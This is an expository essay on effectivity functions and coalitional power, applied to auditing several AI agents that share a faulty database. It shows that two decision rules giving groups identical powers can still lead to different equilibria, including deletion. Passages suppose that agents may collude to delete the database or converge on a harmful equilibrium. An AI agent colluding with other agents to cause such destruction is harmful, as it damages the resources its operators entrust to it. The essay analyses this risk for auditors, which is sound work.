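# What preference-free summaries of coalitional power cannot reveal about multi-agent outcomes

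## How to describe what groups of agents can force

An effectivity function describes power by listing, for every group of agents, the sets of outcomes that the group can force whatever everyone else does. Game theorists introduced it in the early 1980s to study committees and constitutions, and logicians later adapted it to computer programs that interact. It contains no information about what any agent wants, which makes it attractive to people who audit AI systems but also limits what they can learn from it.

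The auditor's problem arises when several AI agents (programs that use an AI model to choose and take actions) work on the same resources. The auditor can read the rules that determine which agent may write to which file, whose approval a change needs, and what happens when two instructions conflict. The agents' goals are harder to inspect. They may be in a trained network that nobody can read reliably, and a new prompt or further training may change them. So the auditor wants to know how much the rules alone establish about what could go wrong.

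We use one small example throughout. Agents 1, 2 and 3 look after a faulty shared database. Together they bring about exactly one of three outcomes, which are repairing the database (a), leaving it alone (b) or deleting it (c). Deletion is the harm the auditor wants to rule out.

### Rules without preferences

The starting point is a *game form*, which Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, describe as "a pure description of a game and its rules". It has four parts:

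- a set N of agents;
- a set A of outcomes;
- for each agent, a set of available strategies;
- an outcome function π, which assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies, one per agent.

A *coalition* is any group of agents, and a single agent or the whole of N also counts as one. A coalition C *can force* a set of outcomes B if its members have some joint strategy that keeps the result inside B whatever the others do. The *effectivity function* E collects all such facts. Peleg and Holzman (2017), in *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, give the standard definition, which in symbols reads:

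B ∈ E(C) if and only if ∃s ∀t : π(s, t) ∈ B

Here s ranges over the joint strategies of C, and t over the joint strategies of the agents outside C.

Suppose the rules for the database give full control to any two agents who act together and none to an agent acting alone. A vote with a tie-break would do this, and so would a rule that lets agent 1 pick which of the other two decides. Three agents form seven coalitions and three outcomes form seven non-empty sets, so the effectivity function is a table of 49 yes-or-no entries. Each single agent gets one yes, for the trivial set {a, b, c}, while each pair and the group of all three get a yes for every set, for a total of 31. Any pair can therefore force {c}, which is deletion, or force {a, b}, which rules deletion out. The table does not show which of these powers a pair would use.

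The formula requires the coalition to have one joint strategy that works against every reply, a condition called alpha-effectivity. Reversing the order of the two quantifiers gives a weaker condition, beta-effectivity, under which the coalition only needs some answer to each thing the others might do. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, illustrates the difference with an example based on a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Two people each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, person 2 has a matching shirt for each colour person 1 might wear, but cannot force a match because no one colour matches both. If person 2 dresses second and sees person 1's shirt, person 2's strategies are functions from person 1's choice to a shirt, and the strategy "wear the same colour" forces a match.

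An auditor of AI agents needs to know which agent acts first and which outputs each agent can read. Even if two agents have the same write permissions, the one that sees the others' moves before making its own may have more power.

Checking the agents one at a time can also miss what they can do together. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, compares two systems, each with two agents who pick left or right and two conceivable outcomes, s and t. In the first system, the outcome is t if both agents pick right and s otherwise. In the second, it is s whatever they pick. In both systems, each agent alone can force s but not t. Together, the agents can force t in the first system but not in the second. If t stands for deletion, a check of individual powers would give the same report for both systems, although two colluding agents could destroy the database in the first.

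Every effectivity function that comes from a game form has two properties:

- *Monotonicity*: a coalition that can force a set can force any larger set containing it. A pair that can force {a} can force {a, b}.
- *Superadditivity*: if two coalitions with no member in common can force B₁ and B₂, then together they can force the overlap of B₁ and B₂. Person 1 can make sure that person 1 wears white, person 2 can do the same for person 2, and so the two can make sure that both wear white.

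Superadditivity provides a consistency check on audits. An audit must be wrong if it finds that agent 1 can force {c} and that agents 2 and 3 can force {a, b}, because the two sets have no outcome in common and some outcome must occur. The properties also imply that a coalition never loses power by gaining a member. Real teams can lose power this way. Pauly gives the example of a team of football-playing robots that can no longer win after a broken robot joins and keeps blocking the opponents' goal. Game forms exclude such cases because each member of a coalition plays whatever strategy the joint plan assigns to it.

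Conversely, Peleg proved that any monotonic and superadditive table of powers comes from some game form, under the mild condition that all the agents together can bring about every outcome. The same table may come from many game forms. In Peleg's setting, where the table represents a constitution, different communities could each adopt their own procedure and still respect the same distribution of power.

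### Adding preferences

A game form becomes a *game* once every agent ranks the outcomes, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) points out that players, preferences and powers together still leave the result open until one adds a *solution concept*, a rule that assigns to each game a set of its outcomes. Different solution concepts reflect different ideas of what makes an outcome stable.

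The best known is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Council of the European Economic Community. Under the Treaty of Rome, between 1958 and 1973, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes. (Luxembourg's vote could never tip the balance on such a proposal, since the others all had even numbers of votes and could not add up to 11.)

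The six countries might now have to choose a budget for a border scheme, with every country preferring any agreed figure to no agreement. France, Belgium and Luxembourg name 5 million, Italy and the Netherlands name 10 million, and Germany names 1 million. No figure reaches 12 votes, so there is no agreement. Yet this is a Nash equilibrium, because the most any one country can do by switching is raise the 5 million figure from 7 votes to 11, one short.

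A *strong Nash equilibrium* must also withstand groups, so no coalition can change its strategies in a way that benefits all its members. The deadlock fails this test because Italy and the Netherlands could switch together to 5 million, which would then have 13 votes, and both would prefer that to no agreement. The deadlock is also not *Pareto optimal*, meaning that some alternative is strictly better for every agent. In this case, every agreed figure is better for all of them than the deadlock. Agents who each respond sensibly to the rest can therefore be stuck at an outcome that they all dislike and that several coalitions have the power to avoid, and a list of those coalitions would not reveal this problem.

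Equilibria can also fail to exist. Suppose Gibbard's two people dress at the same time, and one wants their shirts to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever they put on, one of them would rather have chosen the other colour. Peleg mentions two remedies, letting people randomise and amending the constitution.

Some rules, however, always have a strong Nash equilibrium. Peleg and Holzman describe one that applies when there is exactly one more outcome than there are agents. The agents take turns striking out the remaining outcome they like least, and the last one left is the result. Suppose only agents 1 and 2 look after the database. Agent 1 ranks repair first, then leaving the database alone, then deletion, and agent 2 has the opposite ranking. Agent 1 strikes out deletion, agent 2 strikes out repair, and the database stays as it is. Neither agent can get its first choice, because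 the other strikes it out, and there is no outcome that both prefer to leaving the database alone. The powers behind this rule are very different from those in the three-agent example, since here each agent can prevent deletion on its own.

The *core* applies the idea of coalitional stability to outcomes instead of strategies. An outcome belongs to the core if no coalition can force a set of alternatives that all its members prefer to it. Take the three-agent database again, with full control for any pair, and consider these rankings, best outcome first:

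| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | a, b, c | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |
| Case II | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | empty |

In Case I, agents 1 and 2 both like repair best, so they would move to it from any other outcome. Every pair contains at least one of them, so no pair would move away from repair. In Case II, no outcome is stable, because the moves form the cycle that voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. Agents 2 and 3 would replace repair with deletion, agents 1 and 2 would replace deletion with leaving the database alone, and agents 1 and 3 would replace that with repair.

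The outcome of a strong Nash equilibrium always lies in the core. Otherwise, some coalition would have a joint strategy that guaranteed an outcome all its members preferred, whatever the others did. Its members could then all gain by switching from their equilibrium strategies to that one, so the equilibrium would not be strong. Case II therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium under any rule that gives the agents these powers.

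The effectivity function and the agents' preferences are enough to determine the core. Finding a Nash equilibrium also requires the game form, because the definition depends on what would happen if one agent changed its strategy while the others kept theirs, and the effectivity function does not contain that information.

### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work arrived at effectivity functions at about the same time. In 1981, Peter Gärdenfors was trying to define rights. According to Peleg and Peters (2010), in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, he treated a right as a group paired with a set of social states, where the law entitles the group to a final state in that set. A year later, Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, used effectivity functions to describe the blocking power of coalitions in committees and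 defined the core of an effectivity function. They asked which effectivity functions have a non-empty core for all possible preferences, a question closely related to whether rules with strong equilibria exist.

Peleg's 1998 paper joined the two lines by deriving an effectivity function from a constitution. In that model everybody knows the rights, but preferences may be private, so the definition leaves them out. Peleg was writing about citizens, but the same division applies to the auditor, who knows the rules but not what the agents want.

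Marc Pauly brought the subject into computer science with *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999), which proposed a formal language, now known as coalition logic, for statements about what coalitions can guarantee. Its main formula, [C]φ, means that coalition C has a joint strategy for reaching a state in which φ holds. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) gives a fuller account, attaching a game form to every state of a system so that the agents' actions in one state determine the next. A program can then check such statements against a model of the system.

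In a process with many steps, a group may have the power to bring an outcome about or the power to hold it off indefinitely. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) gives the example of a body of six members. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a subcommittee, which decides by majority which of two versions of a law to propose. The full body then votes, and member 1, the chair, breaks ties. If the body rejects the proposal, the subcommittee has to make another, and this can repeat forever. Members 1, 4 and 5 cannot secure the version they want, but they can stop any law from passing. Members 2, 3 and 4 can make sure that only their version ever passes, but they cannot make sure that anything does. An auditor of AI agents that act in long sequences would want to track both kinds of power.

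Pauly held that effectivity functions capture the essential information about the power of groups but are "too crude to capture all aspects of a situation" in which agents interact. Predicting what agents will do requires taking their preferences into account, but coalition logic as it stood could express what coalitions can achieve, "not what they want to achieve".

One of Pauly's examples shows how an effectivity function loses detail. Suppose agent 1 has a strategy that forces {a} and a looser one that only keeps the outcome within {a, c}. By monotonicity, an agent that can force {a} also counts as able to force {a, c}, so the function would be the same without the looser strategy. But an agent that prefers c to a may well choose the looser strategy, since it leaves c possible. For this reason, Pauly doubted that, once preferences matter, two games should be treated as the same just because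 their effectivity functions agree.

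## Two decision rules with equal group powers and different equilibria

Two rules for the three database agents support Pauly's doubt. They give every coalition the same powers but can lead to different equilibria, even when each agent's ranking of the outcomes is the same under both rules.

Under the *voting rule*, the three agents vote at the same time, each for one outcome, and the outcome with the most votes wins. If all three votes differ, agent 1's vote decides. Equivalently, if agents 2 and 3 vote for the same outcome, it wins, and otherwise the outcome agent 1 voted for wins.

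Under the *kingmaker rule*, agent 1 picks either agent 2 or agent 3 to decide the outcome. At the same time, agents 2 and 3 each name an outcome, and the system carries out the one that the chosen agent named.

### What each coalition can force

The following table goes through the coalitions one by one, with x standing for any outcome.

| Coalition | Voting rule | Kingmaker rule | Sets it can force |
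|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 can impose x by both voting for it | 2 and 3 can impose x by both naming it | only {a, b, c} |
| 2 | 1 and 3 can impose x by both voting for it | 1 can pick 3, which can name x | only {a, b, c} |
| 3 | 1 and 2 can impose x by both voting for it | 1 can pick 2, which can name x | only {a, b, c} |
| 1 and 2 | both vote for x | 1 picks 2, which names x | all seven |
| 1 and 3 | both vote for x | 1 picks 3, which names x | all seven |
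| 2 and 3 | both vote for x | both name x | all seven |
| 1, 2 and 3 | all vote for x | 2 and 3 name x | all seven |

Both rules therefore have the effectivity function from the previous section, so an auditor who saw only this function could not tell which rule was in force. Beta-effectivity, the weaker condition under which a coalition may adapt to what the others do, would not distinguish the rules either. Under both rules, the other two agents can fix the outcome so that no response from the third can change it, and the table stays the same.

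The rules differ in what one agent can change once the others have made their choices, and Nash equilibria depend on this. Suppose agent 2 chooses deletion (c) and agent 3 chooses to leave the database alone (b). Under the voting rule, agent 1 can bring about any of the three outcomes. Under the kingmaker rule, it can choose only between b and c, because nobody has proposed a repair. The effectivity function leaves out this difference because agents 2 and 3 could instead have agreed, which would have left agent 1 without influence under either rule.

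### When all three agents want a repair

Suppose every agent ranks repair (a) first, leaving the database alone second, and deletion last. The voting rule allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of votes, which are easiest to sort by whether agents 2 and 3 agree.

They disagree in 18 combinations. Agent 1's vote then wins, so agent 1 would switch to a if it had voted for anything else. The remaining six combinations, in which agent 1 votes for a, are all equilibria because every agent already has its favourite outcome.

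Agents 2 and 3 agree in the other nine combinations. In three of these, agent 1 votes the same way. No single agent can change a unanimous result, so there is one unanimous equilibrium for each outcome. In the remaining six, agent 1 votes for a different outcome. If either agent 2 or agent 3 changed its vote, agent 1's vote would win, so the combination is an equilibrium only if both prefer their own outcome to agent 1's. This holds when they vote for a and agent 1 votes for b or c, and when they vote for b and agent 1 votes for c.

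The voting rule thus has 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 equilibria, of which nine lead to a repair, two leave the database alone and one deletes it. Deletion can be an equilibrium outcome even though every agent likes it least. These counts are not probabilities, because nothing in the rules makes the equilibria equally likely.

The deletion equilibrium is the unanimous vote for c. An agent might vote for c if it expected the other two to do so, for instance because an outdated entry in a shared log listed deletion as the agreed plan. Its own vote could not save the database, so it would lose nothing by voting for c too. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, note more generally that when the alternative with the most votes wins and there are at least three voters, every alternative wins in some equilibrium, even one that everyone ranks last. They call Nash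 equilibrium "effectively useless" for predicting such votes.

The kingmaker rule has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. The agent that agent 1 picks can get its favourite outcome by naming it, so in any equilibrium the chosen agent names a. Agent 1 can pick either of two agents, and the other one can name any of three outcomes, which makes six combinations. All six are equilibria and lead to a repair.

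So the kingmaker rule protects these agents from an outcome that none of them wants and the voting rule does not, although both rules have the same effectivity function.

The kingmaker rule comes from Schmeidler and Hurwicz's search for rules without a dictator that, for every possible set of rankings, have a Nash equilibrium and only Pareto optimal equilibrium outcomes. In *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria* (1978), they found that such rules exist for three or more people, provided that nobody is indifferent between outcomes or that Pareto optimality only excludes outcomes to which everyone strictly prefers the same alternative. No such rule exists for two people.

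The kingmaker rule shows why three agents are enough. If agents 2 and 3 each name a favourite outcome and agent 1 picks the agent whose proposal it prefers, nobody can gain by changing their choice, so an equilibrium always exists. In any equilibrium, the outcome is a favourite of the chosen agent, so no alternative can be strictly better for everyone.

With two agents, the strike-out rule from the previous section can produce an equilibrium that both like less than a repair. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank repair first and deletion last. They submit rankings, and the system strikes out agent 1's last choice, then agent 2's last choice among the remaining options. If both submit a ranking with repair at the bottom and deletion in the middle, the system strikes out repair and then deletion, and the faulty database stays as it is. Agent 1 cannot improve the outcome by sparing repair, because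 the system would then strike it out as agent 2's last choice. Agent 2 cannot improve it either, because the system has already struck out repair.

### When the agents disagree

Now suppose the agents want different things. The rankings, best outcome first, are:

- agent 1: repair, deletion, leaving the database alone (a, c, b);
- agent 2: deletion, repair, leaving the database alone (c, a, b);
- agent 3: leaving the database alone, repair, deletion (b, a, c).

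If each agent votes sincerely under the voting rule, all three votes differ and agent 1's vote decides, so the agents repair the database. This is an equilibrium. Agent 1 has its favourite outcome. Agent 2 can change the result only by joining agent 3 in voting for b, which agent 2 likes least. Agent 3 can change it only by joining agent 2 in voting for c, which agent 3 likes least.

There are five other equilibria. Three also lead to a repair. In one, all three agents vote for a. In each of the other two, agent 1 and one other agent vote for a, while the third votes for its own favourite. The last two equilibria are the unanimous votes for b and for c. In total, four of the six equilibria repair the database, one leaves it alone and one deletes it.

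Repair is not an equilibrium outcome under the kingmaker rule. The chosen agent always has a reason to name its own favourite, and neither agent 2 nor agent 3 likes repair best. If each names its favourite, agent 1 must choose between deleting the database (c) and leaving it alone (b). It prefers deletion, so it picks agent 2. Agents 1 and 3 would both rather have a repair than a deletion, and could bring it about together if they could coordinate. The rule has three equilibria. In two of them, agent 1 picks agent 2, which names c, and agent 3 names either b or c, so the database is deleted. In the third, agents 2 and 3 both name b and agent 1 picks agent 3, so the database is left alone.

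With these rankings, the voting rule is now the safer one, because sincere behaviour leads to a repair under it and to deletion under the kingmaker rule. This comparison depends on how the agents are likely to play. Checking only whether some equilibrium ends in deletion would not distinguish the two rules, because the unanimous vote for c is still an equilibrium under the voting rule and the kingmaker rule also has an equilibrium that ends in deletion.

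Deletion is consistent with the kingmaker rule's guarantee here because it is agent 2's favourite outcome and therefore Pareto optimal. The guarantee rules out results that are bad for all the agents by their own standards, while the auditor wants to prevent a particular result whatever the agents think of it. *Acceptable representations* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) establishes in general which distributions of power allow a rule with this guarantee, but knowing that a distribution allows one would not help the auditor either. The distribution in the example allows one, but the voting rule has the same distribution and lacks the guarantee.

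The result changes again if agent 1 reads the two proposals before picking and always picks the one it prefers. If agent 2 proposes deletion, agent 3 now does best to propose a repair, because agent 3 prefers a repair to deletion and agent 1 will pick it. Agent 2 cannot prevent this with any other proposal, so the agents repair the database. Unlike in the example of the two shirts, the effectivity function stays the same, since agents 2 and 3 can still impose any outcome by proposing it together, and agent 1 can still commit in advance to picking either agent's proposal. An auditor would need to know what agent 1 can read, even though this doesn't change the table of powers.

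### Excluding dominated strategies

One objection to the deletion equilibrium in the first case is that no sensible agent would vote for the outcome it likes least. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Voting for one's worst outcome is weakly dominated because an agent that votes for c instead of a never gains by it, and loses whenever the choice changes the outcome. Dhillon and Lockwood (1999), in *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?*, consider it very reasonable to exclude such votes.

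In the example, excluding weakly dominated votes restricts agent 1 more than the others because of its special role. Agent 1's vote wins whenever agents 2 and 3 disagree and has no effect when they agree, so voting for anything but its favourite is weakly dominated. For agents 2 and 3, only voting for their own worst outcome is weakly dominated. Under the kingmaker rule, agents 2 and 3 should always name their favourites, but neither of agent 1's choices is dominated, because the better choice depends on what the other two name.

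When everyone wants a repair, the exclusion leaves three of the voting rule's twelve equilibria, and all three repair the database, as the kingmaker rule does. The objection is correct about this case, where the two rules no longer lead to different outcomes.

Excluding dominated strategies does not remove the difference under the second set of rankings. Agent 1 must then vote for a, agent 2 may vote for c or a, and agent 3 may vote for b or a. Agents 2 and 3 can agree only on a, and if they disagree, agent 1's vote for a wins. All four remaining combinations of votes therefore lead to repair, which is the only equilibrium outcome under the voting rule. Under the kingmaker rule, agent 2 names c, agent 3 names b, and agent 1 picks agent 2, so the only equilibrium outcome is deletion. This proves that two rules with the same effectivity function can lead agents with the same rankings to different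 results, even when no agent uses a dominated strategy.

The voting rule can also be less safe than the kingmaker rule, as it is with the cyclical rankings from Case II of the previous section (abc, bca and cab for agents 1, 2 and 3). Under the kingmaker rule, agent 2 names b, agent 3 names c, and agent 1 picks agent 2, so the database stays as it is. Under the voting rule, agent 1 votes for a, the repair. Agents 2 and 3 both prefer deletion to the repair, and they get it if both vote for c. Agent 2 gives up its favourite outcome, b, because if it voted for b, agent 1's vote would win and the result would be the repair, which agent 2 likes least.

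Political scientists call this the chairman's paradox because the member with the tie-breaking vote gets its worst outcome. The usual argument for it excludes weakly dominated strategies, then those that become dominated as a result, and so on. In *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, Alós-Ferrer (2022) calls this procedure controversial and tests the paradox in two other ways. The first, trembling-hand perfection, requires an equilibrium to make sense when agents may occasionally choose a strategy by mistake. Two equilibria pass, the paradoxical one and one in which the chairman gets its favourite outcome. In the database example, the latter is the equilibrium in which agents 1 and 3 vote for a and agent 2 votes for b. The second test also assumes that agents make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, and only the paradoxical equilibrium passes.

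The table below shows the number of equilibria for each outcome and which outcomes remain possible in equilibrium after one round of removing weakly dominated strategies.

| Rankings of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Voting rule: all equilibria | Kingmaker rule: all equilibria | Voting rule: after exclusion | Kingmaker rule: after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, abc, abc | a 9, b 2, c 1 | a 6 | a | a |
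| acb, cab, bac | a 4, b 1, c 1 | b 1, c 2 | a | c |
| abc, bca, cab | a 2, b 1, c 2 | b 2, c 1 | a or c | b |

Meir and colleagues discuss another remedy, which assumes that agents are *truth-biased*. A truth-biased agent votes for its favourite outcome unless it can strictly gain by voting for something else. In the example, this assumption leaves only one outcome in every case. These outcomes match the last two columns, except that only deletion remains for the voting rule in the bottom row. The two rules then give different outcomes for two of the three sets of rankings, and each deletes the database in one case where the other does not.

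### Whether agents avoid dominated strategies

An auditor who excludes dominated strategies uses more information than the table of powers contains. Whether a vote for deletion is dominated depends on what the agent wants and on the full rules of the game.

Excluding weakly dominated votes also rules out less in larger groups. Dhillon and Lockwood show that with more than three voters and ties broken at random, the only weakly dominated vote is one for the voter's worst outcome. Five agents that all want a repair could therefore all vote for their second choice, leaving the database alone, without any of them casting a weakly dominated vote. A second round of exclusion would solve this, because once nobody votes for deletion, a vote to leave the database alone has no advantage over a vote to repair it. Dhillon and Lockwood prove that with three possible outcomes, repeated exclusion leads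 to a single result if more than two thirds of the voters agree on which outcome is worst.

It may have no effect when views are more divided. In one of their examples, six voters form three pairs with the same cyclical rankings as the three agents above. Any of the three alternatives can win in an equilibrium without dominated votes. For instance, if four voters choose a and two choose b, a wins and no single voter can get a better result by voting differently. Trembling-hand perfection is not much stricter. De Sinopoli (2000), in *Sophisticated voting and equilibrium refinements under plurality rule*, shows that it can rule out the election of at most one candidate, whatever the voters' preferences.

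If designers of rules could count on agents to avoid dominated strategies, they could meet almost any standard for what the outcome should be. Palfrey and Srivastava prove this in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies* for three or more agents, none of them indifferent between all outcomes, provided the standard accepts an outcome whenever all agents but one rank it first. But Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that a designer cannot just choose the solution concept that suits the design. In experiments, even changing the labels on the strategies changes people's behaviour. Maskin and Sjostrom suggest that how a designer explains the rules may matter, for example whether the designer tells agents that a certain strategy is dominated. The operator of a group of AI agents could include this in their instructions, but would still have to check whether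 the agents acted on it.

Learning from experience does not reliably remove dominated strategies either. If all three agents keep voting for deletion, no single agent can change the result by voting differently, so an agent that learns only from results has no reason to change. Maskin and Sjostrom describe work by Cabrales and Ponti on a rule that depends on agents avoiding weakly dominated strategies. Under that rule, a population in which more successful strategies gradually spread can settle on the wrong equilibrium, but agents that always choose the best response to the current situation reach the right one.

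Mathematical models of learning support the same conclusion. In standard models, payoffs determine how quickly each strategy becomes more or less common, and *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) notes that weakly dominated strategies need not die out in these models. In the paper's own models, payoffs act on the acceleration of this change, and weakly dominated strategies do die out if the players start without a bias.

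*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) considers *no-regret learning*, a family of methods under which an agent's average result ends up no worse than that of the best single strategy in hindsight. The paper proves that such learning can quickly lead agents, judged by their average behaviour over time, to dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Some algorithms avoid this, but the no-regret property alone does not ensure it. The theorem does not apply directly to the database example, because neither rule there contains a dominated strategy. It is still a reason not to assume that an agent trained by trial and error will avoid such strategies.

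Tests on language models could provide more direct evidence. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model receives a ranking of the candidates, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots before voting. The elections are small enough for a program to try every possible ballot and find any that would help the model. The test measures, among other things, how often a model departs from its sincere ballot when no other ballot would improve the result. An example is a model that joins a unanimous vote for deletion although its ranking places repair above deletion. The paper sets out the test and its baselines but does not report results for language models.

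All these comparisons assume that each agent pursues its own ranking. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, instead study agents that try to help one another. In a *Berge equilibrium*, no agent can be made better off by the others jointly changing their strategies while its own stays fixed. In the database example, any two agents can force any outcome, so they can always give the third its favourite. A Berge equilibrium must therefore give all three agents their favourite outcome. If they all like repair best, every Berge equilibrium leads to a repair under both rules, and the unanimous vote for deletion is not a Berge equilibrium. If their favourites differ, neither rule has a Berge equilibrium. For such agents, the auditor could work out the equilibrium outcomes in the example from the effectivity function and the rankings, without knowing which of the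 two rules is in force.

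## What group powers alone can establish

The table of powers cannot distinguish the voting rule from the kingmaker rule, but it is enough to answer some questions about equilibria. With some tables, no rule can guarantee an equilibrium for every set of preferences. With others, a designer can find a rule whose equilibria are always good. The second result is weaker for an auditor, because the rule in use may be a different one with the same table.

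### From a table of powers to a rule

Peleg proved the representation theorem, by which every monotonic and superadditive table comes from some game form, by building a rule directly from the table. Under this rule, every agent announces three things at the same time:

- a coalition that it belongs to, together with a set of outcomes that this coalition can force according to the table;
- a number between 1 and n, where n is the number of agents;
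- a list that selects one outcome from every possible set of outcomes.

A coalition becomes active if all its members announce it together with the same set of outcomes. The final outcome must belong to the sets of all active coalitions, and superadditivity ensures that these sets have at least one outcome in common. The remainder when the sum of the announced numbers is divided by n selects one agent, whose list determines which of the remaining outcomes occurs.

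A coalition can force any set the table assigns to it by announcing that set. It cannot force any other set. Suppose the table does not assign the set B to coalition C. The agents outside C can announce their own coalition with the set of all outcomes, which restricts nothing, and one of them can choose its number so that its list determines the outcome. By superadditivity, the active coalitions inside C restrict the outcome to a set that the table assigns to C. By monotonicity, that set is not contained in B, so the deciding agent can select an outcome outside B.

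This rule gives each of the three database agents 1,584 strategies (22 combinations of coalition and set × 3 numbers × 24 lists), compared with three under the voting rule. *On effectivity functions of game forms* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2010) gives a construction in which the number of strategies grows only in proportion to the size of the table, whereas with the earlier methods of Moulin and Peleg it can be doubly exponential in that size.

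Four rules so far produce the database table: the voting rule, the kingmaker rule, the version in which agent 1 reads the proposals first, and Peleg's construction. Several rules usually produce the same table because it records only what each coalition can guarantee. A designer can change the outcome of one combination of strategies without changing the table, unless the change creates or destroys a guarantee.

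Pauly stated a version of the theorem that does not assume all the agents together can bring about every outcome. This version can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes, as Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini showed with a counterexample in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*. Their example has a single agent, the outcomes are the natural numbers, and the agent can force a set of outcomes exactly when the set is infinite. This table meets all of Pauly's conditions, but no rule can produce it. Under any rule, a lone agent's choice of strategy determines a single number, so the agent can force a set with only one member.

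Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by requiring that if all the agents together can force a set, they can also force some single outcome in it. This condition always holds when the number of outcomes is finite, as in the database example. Peleg's version also holds for infinite sets, because it assumes that the whole group can force every non-empty set. If the agents together cannot narrow the result down to one outcome, for instance because chance plays a part, the auditor can add a fictitious agent that settles what they leave open. Goranko and colleagues prove that adding this agent need not change the powers of any coalition of the original agents.

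### Ruling out strong equilibria

The outcome of a strong Nash equilibrium always lies in the core. An auditor who knows the effectivity function and the preferences can therefore exclude any outcome outside the core as a strong equilibrium outcome, under every rule that gives groups those powers.

The kingmaker rule led to deletion when agents 1, 2 and 3 had the rankings acb, cab and bac. Under these rankings, agents 1 and 2 prefer repair to leaving the database alone, and agents 1 and 3 prefer repair to deletion. Any pair has full control, so only repair is in the core. No deletion equilibrium is therefore strong under the kingmaker rule or any other rule with the same table.

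However, the core does not determine whether a strong equilibrium exists. Under the voting rule, the unanimous vote for repair is a strong equilibrium, because no two agents prefer the same other option over repair. Under the kingmaker rule, these rankings give no strong equilibrium, because repair is not even a Nash equilibrium outcome.

### Gibbard's shirts

In Gibbard's example, the table alone proves that an equilibrium is missing. Let wb be the outcome in which person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue, and so on for the other three. Person 1 can force {ww, wb} by wearing white or {bw, bb} by wearing blue. Person 2 can force {ww, bw} by wearing white or {wb, bb} by wearing blue. Each can also force any set that contains one of their own two sets, and together they can force any outcome. Neither person alone can force a match, {ww, bb}, or a mismatch, {wb, bw}.

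Suppose, as before, that person 1 wants the shirts to match and person 2 wants them to differ. Then no rule with this table has a Nash equilibrium. If the outcome is a match, person 2 can gain by switching to a strategy that produces a mismatch, because no strategy of person 1 forces a match. If the outcome is a mismatch, person 1 can gain in the same way.

Letting person 2 dress second does create an equilibrium, but only by giving person 2 more power, which changes the table.

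The problem in the shirt example also affects the familiar game form with two players, two strategies each and four different outcomes, as Peleg and Peters (2010) point out in *Nash consistent representation through lottery models*. Two AI agents that each control one on/off setting of a shared service would face this game form if the four combinations of settings had four different results.

Randomising restores an equilibrium. *Nash consistent representation of effectivity functions through lottery models* (Peleg and Peters, 2009) adds lotteries that give each of several outcomes an equal chance. It proves that every monotonic and superadditive effectivity function, extended in this way, has a game form with a Nash equilibrium for all preferences, as long as agents prefer lotteries that shift probability towards better outcomes. An auditor may still be unable to rule out a harmful outcome.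 If the two people care only about whether their shirts match, both can toss a fair coin in equilibrium, and each of the four outcomes, including any harmful one, then occurs a quarter of the time.

### What the others cannot prevent

The argument about the shirts relied on what each person could not be stopped from reaching. The *polar* of an effectivity function, written E*, collects these facts for every coalition. A set B belongs to E*(C) if it shares an outcome with every set that the agents outside C can force:

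B ∈ E*(C) if and only if B ∩ D ≠ ∅ for every D ∈ E(N∖C)

Equivalently, the others cannot keep the outcome out of B, which is the condition for beta-effectivity. The polar can be computed from the table alone, so two rules with the same effectivity function also have the same beta-effectivity. Beta-effectivity therefore could not separate the voting rule from the kingmaker rule.

In the shirt example, {ww, bb} belongs to E*(1) and {wb, bw} belongs to E*(2). Each person can reach their own set after seeing the other's choice, but the sets have no outcome in common, so the two people cannot both succeed. In the database example, the polar equals the effectivity function. A pair can reach any outcome it chooses despite a single agent's opposition, and it can stop a single agent from reaching any particular outcome. An effectivity function is *maximal* if it is superadditive and equal to its polar,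 meaning that a coalition can force whatever the others cannot prevent.

### When some rule has good equilibria

Peleg, Peters and Storcken (2002), in *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions*, used the polar to work out which powers are compatible with equilibrium. For a monotonic and superadditive effectivity function, some game form has a Nash equilibrium for all preferences if and only if the following condition holds:

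if B₁ ∈ E*(1), …, Bₙ ∈ E*(n), then B₁ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ ≠ ∅

The condition requires that whenever each agent is assigned a set of outcomes that the others cannot keep it from reaching, these sets have an outcome in common. If they did not, each agent might prefer every outcome in its own set to every outcome outside it. Any outcome would then lie outside some agent's set, and that agent could reach an outcome it prefers by changing its strategy. Proving that the condition is also sufficient is harder.

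*Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* gives an example in which a woman could marry either of two men, and all three people have the right to stay single. Any two of them can ensure that no marriage takes place, so that outcome belongs to every set in each person's polar, and the condition holds. The same reasoning applies whenever every group of all agents but one can force the same default outcome.

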